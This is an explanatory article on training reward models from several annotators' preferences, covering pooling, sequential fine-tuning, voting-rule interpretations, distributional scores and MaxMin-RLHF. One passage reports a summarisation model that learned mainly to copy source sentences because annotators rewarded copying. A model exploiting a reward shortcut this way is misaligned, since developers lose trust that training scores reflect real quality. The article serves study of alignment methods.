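# Training one reward model on the preferences of several people: pooling, sequential fine-tuning and retained data

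## What is a reward model, and what changes when several people supply the labels?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on human choices, so that outputs people chose score higher than outputs people rejected. They then train a second system, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. The policy is typically a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better.

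Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare outputs from the current system, supervised learning fits a reward model to their comparisons, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to produce outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Developers tend to repeat these steps. In the formal version, the feedback comes from "a human" whose desires fit some reward function. But RLHF at scale needs many evaluators, and the method doesn't specify whose preferences the policy should follow (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

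A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one an annotator chose. For example, the prompt might be a question about cold medicine, and the annotator might choose between a two-sentence answer S and a full-page answer L. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026 edition), Lambert notes that some interfaces also record how strongly the annotator prefers one output, on a scale of up to eight points, but that developers still reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training. The label shows only which answer the annotator preferred, and both may be wrong.

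There also isn't always a right answer for the label to match. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes these labels as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and gives the example of a labeller who prefers the longer response because it looks more helpful. Another reasonable person might find that response padded.

### From choices to a score

Nearly every reward model gets from clicks to numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a hidden strength, and assumes that a judge picks an output with a probability equal to its share of the pair's combined strength. Lambert rewrites each strength as e raised to a score, after which only the difference between the scores matters:

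P(y₁ chosen over y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Chess ratings also predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings.

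Training then minimises a loss, a penalty averaged over all the preference pairs. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is how much higher the model scores the chosen output than the rejected one. The logistic function converts this difference into the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The negative logarithm then converts that probability into a penalty, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50%, and 2.3 for 10%. Each training step raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest changes where the model was confidently wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process as logistic regression on reward differences, and treats the resulting score as a proxy that developers should check against held-back pairs, not as a measurement of quality.

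When a question comes up many times and people choose S in a share p of the cases, the average loss takes the form of a cross-entropy between the labels and the model's predictions. Write g for the gap r(S) − r(L):

average loss = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

The first term pulls the gap up, weighted by the share of labels for S, and the second pulls it down, weighted by the share for L. They balance where σ(g) = p, which gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)). With enough data and a flexible enough network, the gap therefore settles at the log-odds that people choose S.

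### Who gave the labels in 2017

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, but that year *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, showed that the approach worked with deep networks. Most later work builds on their method. Their annotators watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that an annotator could not compare stayed out of the database. When fitting the reward model, they also assumed a 10% chance that any response was random, and they used the same figure for every annotator.

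Most of the annotators were contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. One author labelled two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The authors also supplied the labels for the novel behaviours, including the simulated robot's backflip, which took 900 comparisons. For reference, the paper also used a synthetic annotator, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

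The experiments used several labellers, but had them apply largely the same standard, set out in instructions that Christiano and colleagues reprint in the longer version of the paper. For the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors were told to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. A contractor who preferred high jumps to forward progress would have been making a mistake. The paper mentions disagreement between contractors only once, when discussing the Atari games, where human labels often did somewhat worse than the same number of synthetic ones. It suggests labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling as causes, but the experiments do not separate them.

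In the Atari set-up, the reward model trained on a rolling buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. A full run with human feedback used 5,500 labels, so by the end the earliest 2,500 had dropped out of training. If one contractor had supplied those labels and another the rest, only the second contractor's labels would still have been in the buffer.

### The missing name

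Each entry in the database from those experiments contains two clips and the choice between them. The modern loss likewise takes a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Neither identifies the person who chose. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call this loss "agnostic to users" and compare it to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average.

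Two imaginary annotators, Ana and Ben, compare a short answer S with a long answer L. Ana likes brevity and chooses S with probability 0.9, while Ben likes detail and chooses S with probability 0.2. A reward model trained only on Ana's labels converges to a gap r(S) − r(L) of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. Training only on Ben's labels gives a gap of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 0.25 = −1.39. Each model accurately represents its annotator, but a policy that maximises the score from Ana's model writes short answers, and one that maximises the score from Ben's model writes long ones.

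Pooling the labels without names permanently loses some of this information. If half of a population always chooses S and the other half always chooses L, single anonymous labels from it look exactly like labels from a population in which everybody chooses at random with equal probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, that when annotators differ, no finite dataset of pairwise choices identifies the underlying mix of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more outputs. A single score can still recover some aggregate, such as the Borda score, which is the chance that an output beats a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over annotators.

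The formula can easily be extended to include who gave each label, but how this is done matters. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which all annotators share one set of scores and each has a personal trust number that multiplies the gap between scores. With a trust of 1 for Ana and −0.63 for Ben, the formula reproduces both of their probabilities exactly, but it treats Ben as reporting the reverse of the truth. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust number gives an equally good fit in which Ana is the contrarian instead. This model suits a crowd in which a few people deliberately give wrong labels, but it misrepresents the disagreement between two people who want different things.

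### Conflict and interference

Suppose Ana and Ben both judge the cold-medicine question. A single score has only one gap between the two answers, and to match both annotators that gap would have to be 2.20 and −1.39 at once. More data, a larger network or more careful scheduling cannot fix this. Conflict means that two annotators prefer opposite answers to the same question, so a single score cannot satisfy both.

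Here, two people give "opposite answers" if they would usually choose differently, since a single click is noisy. Two people with exactly Ana's tastes, judging independently, would still disagree 18% of the time, and Ana and Ben would agree 26% of the time. A raw agreement rate, such as the roughly 73% between labellers that Kaufmann and colleagues quote from one language-model project, therefore reflects both noise and real differences of taste.

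Now suppose Ana judges only medical prompts and Ben only travel prompts. Their tastes differ as much as before, but their labels don't conflict, because a score that favours short answers on medicine and long ones on travel fits them all. Training on Ben's labels after Ana's can still make the model fit Ana's labels less well. This is called interference, which means that later training damages an earlier preference the model could have kept alongside the new one.

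A toy model with three weights shows how. One weight stands for "short is better" in general, one for "short is better on medicine" and one for "short is better on travel". The gap on a medical or travel prompt is the general weight plus the weight for that topic. All three weights start at zero.

1. Training on Ana's labels raises the general and medical weights equally, to 1.10 each, which gives the correct medical gap of 2.20.
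2. Ben's turn comes, with travel prompts only. The travel gap starts at 1.10, because Ana's training raised the general weight, and it has to fall to −1.39. Training splits the fall equally between the general weight, which ends at −0.14, and the travel weight, which ends at −1.24.
3. The medical gap is now −0.14 + 1.10, or about 0.95. The model's estimate that Ana chooses the short answer has gone from 90% to 72%, although Ben never judged a medical prompt.

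Yet the same three weights could have fit both people's preferences, with the general weight at 0, the medical weight at 2.20 and the travel weight at −1.39. Training on Ben's labels alone did not favor these values over others that fit his preferences equally well.

The usual measure, forgetting, would miss this damage. Forgetting is the fall in accuracy on an earlier annotator's held-out pairs, and accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. S still scores higher on medicine, so the accuracy on Ana's pairs hasn't changed. If the gap had crossed zero, accuracy would have dropped, but conflict and interference both lower accuracy, so the drop alone would not have shown which was the cause.

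In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one set of preferences and then on another, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one setting, the first set was about helpfulness and the second about harmlessness. They found that no pair had opposite labels in the two sets and only 0.86% of prompts overlapped, so there was almost no conflict in the strict sense. Training on harmlessness still cut accuracy on the helpfulness pairs from 66.1% to 55.4%, compared with 50% for the untouched base model.

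That looks like interference. But training on helpfulness alone had already lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%, below the base model, which suggests that the two sets conflict more broadly than by contradicting each other on particular pairs. The experiment trained a policy on two objectives, not a reward model on two people's preferences, so it is only loosely comparable to the case of Ana and Ben. It does show that training on one set can reduce accuracy on another even when their prompts are different.

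### Four ways to train on Ana and Ben

With two annotators and one network, a developer has four main arrangements to choose from.

1. Pooling. Ana's and Ben's pairs go into one shuffled dataset, without names, and the model trains on all of it. Fitting the group's mean preference in this way is more common than learning each person's separately, according to Kaufmann and colleagues.
2. Sequential fine-tuning without old data. The model trains on Ana's pairs, and training then continues from the resulting weights on Ben's pairs alone.
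3. Sequential fine-tuning with retained data, also known as replay. The order is the same, but some or all of Ana's pairs stay in the mix while the model trains on Ben's.
4. An annotator-conditioned reward model. The network receives the annotator's identity as an extra input, so it can score the same answer high for Ana and low for Ben.

Sequential arrangements come about because labels arrive over time. Lambert describes vendors who deliver preference data in weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks. If the annotators change between batches, a model trained on each batch in turn is also trained on different people's labels in turn. Reward models are fine-tuned sequentially in practice, at least from one dataset to the next. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to a second preference dataset, with pictures from newer generators, and warns that plain fine-tuning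 on the new data may erase what the model learned from the old. Its remedy is to restrict the direction of the weight updates. Replay is the other classic remedy, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists it among the standard defences for language models trained on a series of tasks.

Only the annotator-conditioned model can represent a conflict instead of settling it, because it gives the cold-medicine question one gap for Ana and another for Ben. It needs little extra data, only a label for each pair's annotator, which can be an anonymous number. Barreto and colleagues point out that whoever collected the pairs already had this information. A new person is harder to handle because the model has no number for them, so Barreto and colleagues' version has to learn that person's preferences from a few new comparisons.

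## What does one score learn from people who disagree?

Pooling is the usual arrangement, and for a single question its result takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the cold-medicine question comes up many times, with Ana supplying a share w of the labels and Ben the rest. The share of labels that favour the short answer S is then

p = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

The model isn't given the annotators' names, so the gap between the two scores settles at the log-odds of this combined share, ln(p / (1 − p)). With equal amounts of data from each annotator, p is 0.55 and the gap is 0.20. If Ana supplies 80% of the labels, p is 0.76 and the gap is 1.15.

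Ana's and Ben's tastes are the same in both cases and only the amount each of them labelled has changed, so a person's share of the data works as a voting weight. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive this for any number of groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted choice rate equals the average of the groups' choice rates, weighted by how often each group supplies the label. They also prove that the pooled reward must differ from a distinctive group's own reward by a margin that grows as the group's share shrinks. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, their reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell to 42%.

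A contractor who labels 3,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who labels 300, if they judge the same questions. A developer who kept the annotators' names can correct this by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator supplied. Without the names, the developer can't tell which labels should get less weight.

Pooling averages people's choice probabilities rather than their scores. Ana picks the short answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and Ben picks the other answer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −1.39. The midpoint of these gaps is 0.41, about twice the gap that pooling gives. Pooling also gives more influence to the more consistent person, so the short answer scores higher once Ana supplies about 43% of the labels.

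The policy can magnify a gap as small as 0.20. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the usual objective with its drift penalty, the trained policy's probability for each output is its starting probability multiplied by e raised to β times its score, then rescaled. Here β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the starting policy writes short and long answers equally often, the trained policy writes short answers 55% of the time at β = 1, which happens to match the annotators' split, and 88% of the time at β = 10. With no penalty, it never writes a long answer.

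### The majority can lose

With two outputs, the pooled model sides with the majority of the labels. With three or more, it may not.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs in the same order as their Borda scores, which come from a voting rule.

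The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, and that each output's score can be set freely rather than computed by a network. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the best scores may be infinite.

Halpern and colleagues restate the result with a short proof, and allow the outputs to come from any distribution, not only a uniform one. At the minimum of the loss, a very small change to any one score leaves the loss essentially unchanged. For a given output, that happens when its average predicted win rate against outputs from the distribution equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. An output's predicted win rate against the same distribution rises with its score, so the scores must rank the outputs in the same order as the Borda scores do. They trace the underlying equation back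 to Zermelo.

Now suppose five people judge three outputs without any noise. Three of them rank the outputs A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. So 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everybody prefers B to C. If all pairs come up equally often, the Borda scores are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Take C out of the dataset and A wins.

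With C's score fixed at 0, minimizing the loss gives A a score of about 1.24 and B a score of about 1.55, so the model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B. B's unanimous wins over C raise its score, and the model uses that same score to compare B with A. The resulting order B, A, C agrees with 67% of the labels, while A, B, C would agree with 73%.

B may be a reasonable winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over those with strong support from a narrower majority. They also note the standard complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

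Borda scores also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information only slightly inconveniences them and matters a great deal to the minority who need it, but every label counts the same, so training steers the chatbot away from it. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels still go against it.

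A better method of fitting the reward model wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not, in general, determine which output has the higher average benefit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar result for two annotators and two outputs. For any method and any size of error, there is a pair of annotators whose average reward the method misses by at least that much. The Borda ranking and the average-benefit ranking do agree when the differences between annotators behave like random noise of the same kind on every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that counting the intensity of preferences gives more influence to the people with the most extreme ones.

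Borda voting also rewards lying. If the three people who rank A first claim to prefer C to B, B's score drops to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. An annotator who understood the training procedure could lie in this way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how well the theorem describes real reward models, using synthetic outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's value to every annotator was its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth double its number to half of the annotators and nothing to the other half. The average value therefore rose smoothly past 0.8, while the Borda score dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score.

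That experiment had one simple dimension, whereas a large network computes all its scores from shared weights, so it can't change one score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score has to be a linear function of fixed features, the trained model can rank one output below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Ranking by true Borda scores never does this. A real reward model may therefore have Borda's faults but lack some of its guarantees.

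### Which outputs were in the comparison

In the five-person case, how often C appears determines whether A or B wins, although nobody ranks C first. If developers draw both outputs of each pair independently from one pool, A wins when C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B wins when C makes up more. C's share depends on the system that wrote the outputs, not on what the five people want.

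Near-copies can change the result in the same way. Suppose the pool also contains three paraphrases of B, and people split evenly between any two of the four versions. B's unanimous wins over C now make up a smaller share of its comparisons. Its Borda score falls to 0.58 while A's stays at 0.6, so A now wins instead of B.

Procaccia and colleagues want reward learning to be robust to approximate clones, meaning that when a near-duplicate of an existing output is added, the two should receive nearly the same score and the other scores should barely change. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training lacks this property. This could matter in practice because language models produce many paraphrases.

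Their fix weights each output by its uniqueness. Every possible answer is represented as a point in space, and an output's weight is the fraction of that space closer to it than to any other output in the dataset. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by both outputs' weights. In their example on a unit square, an output at one corner has a weight of 0.375. When a near-clone is added beside it, the clone takes most of that weight, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other outputs' weights change only a little. Four versions of B would likewise share roughly the weight of one, which increases C's influence and makes B the winner again.

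To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance got the highest average score on the original dataset, but art did once the dataset contained clones. With the weighted loss, adding clones hardly changed the averages. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show how common the problem is.

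The weights also depend on how distance is measured, so someone has to decide when two answers count as close. The repair only deals with copies, so including C, which is a different answer, still switches the winner from A to B.

### Majority labels and soft labels

When several annotators judge the same pair of outputs, many developers take a majority vote and record only the winner. Others record a soft label, the fraction of annotators who chose each output.

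Soft labels preserve only the information that pooling preserves. A pair labeled 0.55 contributes the same average loss as a hundred separate clicks, 55 of them for S. The gap for a crowd split evenly between people like Ana and people like Ben is therefore 0.20 again. Like anonymous clicks, the label doesn't show whether people are indifferent or divided.

A majority vote also discards the size of the majority. With a large enough panel, S wins every vote on the cold-medicine question, so the label is always S and the gap keeps growing until something else in training stops it. A 55% majority then produces the same labels as a 95% one. Small panels exaggerate the gap less. Three random members of this crowd choose S by majority 57% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.30.

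Halpern and colleagues point out that majority labels also change the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the five-person case, A beats both B and C, so A wins, and removing C or paraphrasing B doesn't change that. But the three people who like A best now decide every pair, so the other two people's labels have no effect.

Head-to-head majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank three outputs A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, and training gives the outputs equal scores under either kind of label. Halpern and colleagues discuss one alternative that doesn't use scores, Nash learning from human feedback. It trains the policy directly on pairwise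 choice rates and aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy would produce a mix of the three outputs.

Experiments comparing soft labels with majority labels have given mixed results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with each kind of label on datasets with several annotators per pair, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. When the training data was MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) and soft labels gave higher accuracy on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%). When it was HelpSteer3, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks.

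The advantage of soft labels was clearer in the predicted probabilities on PPE-P. Fang and colleagues measured the quality of these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better. After training on MultiPref, the score was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. After training on HelpSteer3, it was 0.267 with soft labels and 0.285 with majority labels. These results are consistent with majority labels making a model too confident about close calls.

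### Scores with a spread

Another way to record disagreement is to give each output a range of values instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning, and try two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and treats the output's value as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability that someone chooses a over b is then

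P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part that the logistic function plays in Bradley–Terry. The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed grid of values, so it can give an output two peaks, one for the people who love it and one for the people who hate it.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the researchers mixed the halves without giving the model a label for which half each pair came from. For each half and for the mixture, they computed r², the share of the variation in value that the outputs themselves explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on the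 mixture. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

r² fell when the labels came from two standards. But it was 0.53 both for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the other, so an r² value can only be interpreted by comparing it with values for other datasets under the same version. It also doesn't show whether the hidden context is a second objective, a second group of people or carelessness.

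The researchers then tested whether the models scored a safe answer higher than a harmful one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is agreement with annotators on ordinary prompts.

| Training labels | Model and how it ranks outputs | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
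|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | Ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | Ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Adding a spread did not help by itself, since both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model when outputs were ranked by their means. The improvement came from ranking outputs by the bottom of their range, so that an answer strongly disfavoured in some labels scored badly however much it was favoured in others. That makes sense for harmful answers. For the cold-medicine question, it would penalise both the short and the long answer, because some people dislike each, and favour a middling answer that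 nobody minds.

The spread may also be uninformative. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. If 55% choose S, the model can fit that with means 0.18 apart and spreads of 1, or with means 1.8 apart and spreads of 10. This doesn't undermine the results in the table, since rescaling everything together changes neither r² nor the order of the percentiles. But when Fang and colleagues trained such models, the means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the mean.

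Their fix is to add two coarse labels for each output, saying whether its value is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one, which sorts outputs into bad, normal and good. The probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an output has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

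With these anchors, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% after training on MultiPref, and from 78.7% to between 79.9% and 83.8% after training on HelpSteer3. The results on PPE-P were less clear. After training on MultiPref, the model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model with soft labels. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, and a separate, larger reward model rated the chosen answers higher when they were picked by a lower percentile.

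It's hard to know how much of this comes from representing disagreement. The anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators who disagreed, and the comparison models without anchors didn't get that extra information. A benchmark with one correct choice per pair also can't show whether the spread matches how divided people are.

Even if the model gave the correct spread for every output, it would not show who holds which view. Suppose a conversation has two answers, and the first is worth +1 to Ana and −1 to Ben. The second could have the same values or the reverse. Both options have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, so the model can't distinguish them. But the same values would bring the totals to +2 for Ana and −2 for Ben, while the reversed values would bring both totals to 0.

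In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection and accept that it matters for sequences of decisions but not for single answers. They propose learning a set of complete reward functions, ideally including one for each group. Their algorithm starts with many random candidates and goes through the preference pairs in random order. At each pair it drops the candidates that get it wrong, unless all of them do, so different orders leave different candidates. It then makes small random changes to the remaining candidates and repeats. The method doesn't need annotators' names, but somebody still has to decide which of the reward functions the policy should follow.

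### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues' answer to that last question is to follow whichever group is currently doing worst. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains a single policy, at every step finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for drift.

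Separate reward models preserve the conflict between groups until policy training, when it has to be resolved, and they keep larger groups from getting more weight because of their size. But like annotator-conditioned models, they require a record of which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per person is not enough for objectives that favour broadly appealing answers over polarising ones. Two can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

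Comparing groups is also difficult because someone has to choose a common zero for their scores. Only the gaps between scores count in training, so a developer could add 10 to all of Ana's scores, and she would never be the worst off. Suppose each person's less-preferred answer counts as 0, so that a short answer is worth 2.20 to Ana and a long one is worth 1.39 to Ben. Ignoring the drift penalty, the policy that does best for the worst-off person writes short answers 39% of the time. If zero is instead the midpoint between each person's two scores, which fits the labels equally well, the best policy writes short answers 50% of the time.

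In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated equal-sized groups of annotators with opposing preferences, then compared the trained policy's answers with the original language model's. In one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's, while a policy trained on one pooled reward model won 56.0% and 52.0%. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage was smaller in the other two pairs. But the test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence that MaxMin-RLHF does better than pooling when groups are equal in size.

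Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found a problem with MaxMin-RLHF when the worst-off group is small. The method gives that group full weight in the objective but learns the group's preferences from its own labels, which are few. In their replication on film reviews, the minority needed about 20% of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority.

Their alternative trains one shared layer on everybody's labels and gives each group its own weights on top, so the reward learned for a minority can use what the two groups' preferences have in common. In another film-review test, with a minority of 1%, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, while a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. On grade-school maths problems, where both groups wanted correct answers but the minority wanted longer explanations, the minority's score rose from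 0.239 to 0.310 at a 1% share. MaxMin-RLHF did better when the minority's share was 15% (0.317 against 0.277) or 20% (0.296 against 0.270).

Sharing therefore seems to help most when the minority has too few labels to learn from alone. But the researchers wrote the groups' preferences themselves and made them overlap. Real annotators may have less in common. A group that appears poorly served may also consist of people who labeled carelessly, in which case training would prioritize fitting the policy to their mistakes.

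## Is disagreement between annotators error or a difference in values?

A careless annotator and a dissenting one look alike in pooled data, since both supply labels that go against the rest. If the disagreement is error, the labels are noisy measurements of one correct answer, and averaging cancels the noise. If it is a difference in values, the annotators want different things, and averaging is a collective decision about whose wishes count and how much. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but an argument that averaging removes noise doesn't justify using it to make a collective decision.

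### Averaging as error correction

The classic argument for averaging away error is the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority vote of an odd number of voters, three or more, is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

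If each annotator is independently right with probability p = 0.6, the majority of three annotators is right 65% of the time (all three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two with probability 0.432). The majority is right 75% of the time with 11 annotators and 98% with 101. If p is 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose annotators are right 65% of the time on most questions, but only 40% of the time on the fifth of questions where a padded answer looks better than it is. Their average accuracy is 60%. A panel of 101 would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 80%, and hiring more people wouldn't help.

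In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and it learned mostly to copy sentences from the source. Three annotators, by majority vote, still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some annotators checked for copying because that was a quick way to confirm accuracy, and a majority vote can't remove a shortcut that most annotators share. Copied sentences usually were accurate, so the preference had some basis, but it wasn't the notion of quality that the researchers wanted the model to learn.

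The theorem also covers only which answer wins. In a reward model, labels that are right 60% of the time give a score gap of 0.41 between the two answers, no matter how many labels there are. If disagreement is error, that gap measures how reliably people can spot the better answer, not how much better it is.

### Averaging as a decision

If Ana and Ben just like answers of different lengths, there is no correct answer for p to refer to. A 60% share of the labels then describes the preferences of the people the developer hired, and someone has to justify why those people should decide and why a majority of them should prevail. Choosing between Borda scores, head-to-head majorities and the worst-off group's reward becomes a question of fairness, whereas if the disagreement were error, it would be a question of which rule gives the correct answer most often.

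In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, so there are four cases in total.

| Role | What annotators supply | Whom to hire | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developers' own judgment, applied to cases they have no time for | People who reproduce the developers' judgments | Noise |
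| Evidence about facts | Information on a question with an independent answer | People with relevant expertise | Noise |
| Evidence about a community | A picture of what the community thinks | Usually a representative sample | The spread of opinion that developers want to measure |
| Authority | A decision that gives developers a reason to comply | A random, representative sample | A dispute to settle fairly |

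Coyne thinks a majority label is usually enough when annotators extend the developer's own judgment, and often enough when they provide evidence about facts, but that the full percentages are needed when they provide evidence about a community's standards. When annotators have the authority to decide how the model should behave, the choice of how to combine their labels needs a moral argument, though majority rule is the usual starting point. A lone contractor has no such authority over a chatbot, but a representative group might if the developer has agreed to let it decide.

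In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and no broader notion of human values. Coyne classes this as extension, and notes that the researchers counted it against applicants for the annotation work if they agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. A sincere judgment could therefore be treated as an error because the researchers didn't share it.

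Combining roles can defeat the purpose. If a developer recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with the developer's own labels, the panel is no longer representative. Coyne warns that a company could also advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, and so appear to give up responsibility it still holds.

Vague instructions can also cause disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a phrase that doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or the annotator's own standards. Two people with identical values could give different labels because they interpreted the instructions differently. Coyne suggests this may partly explain the low agreement many projects report.

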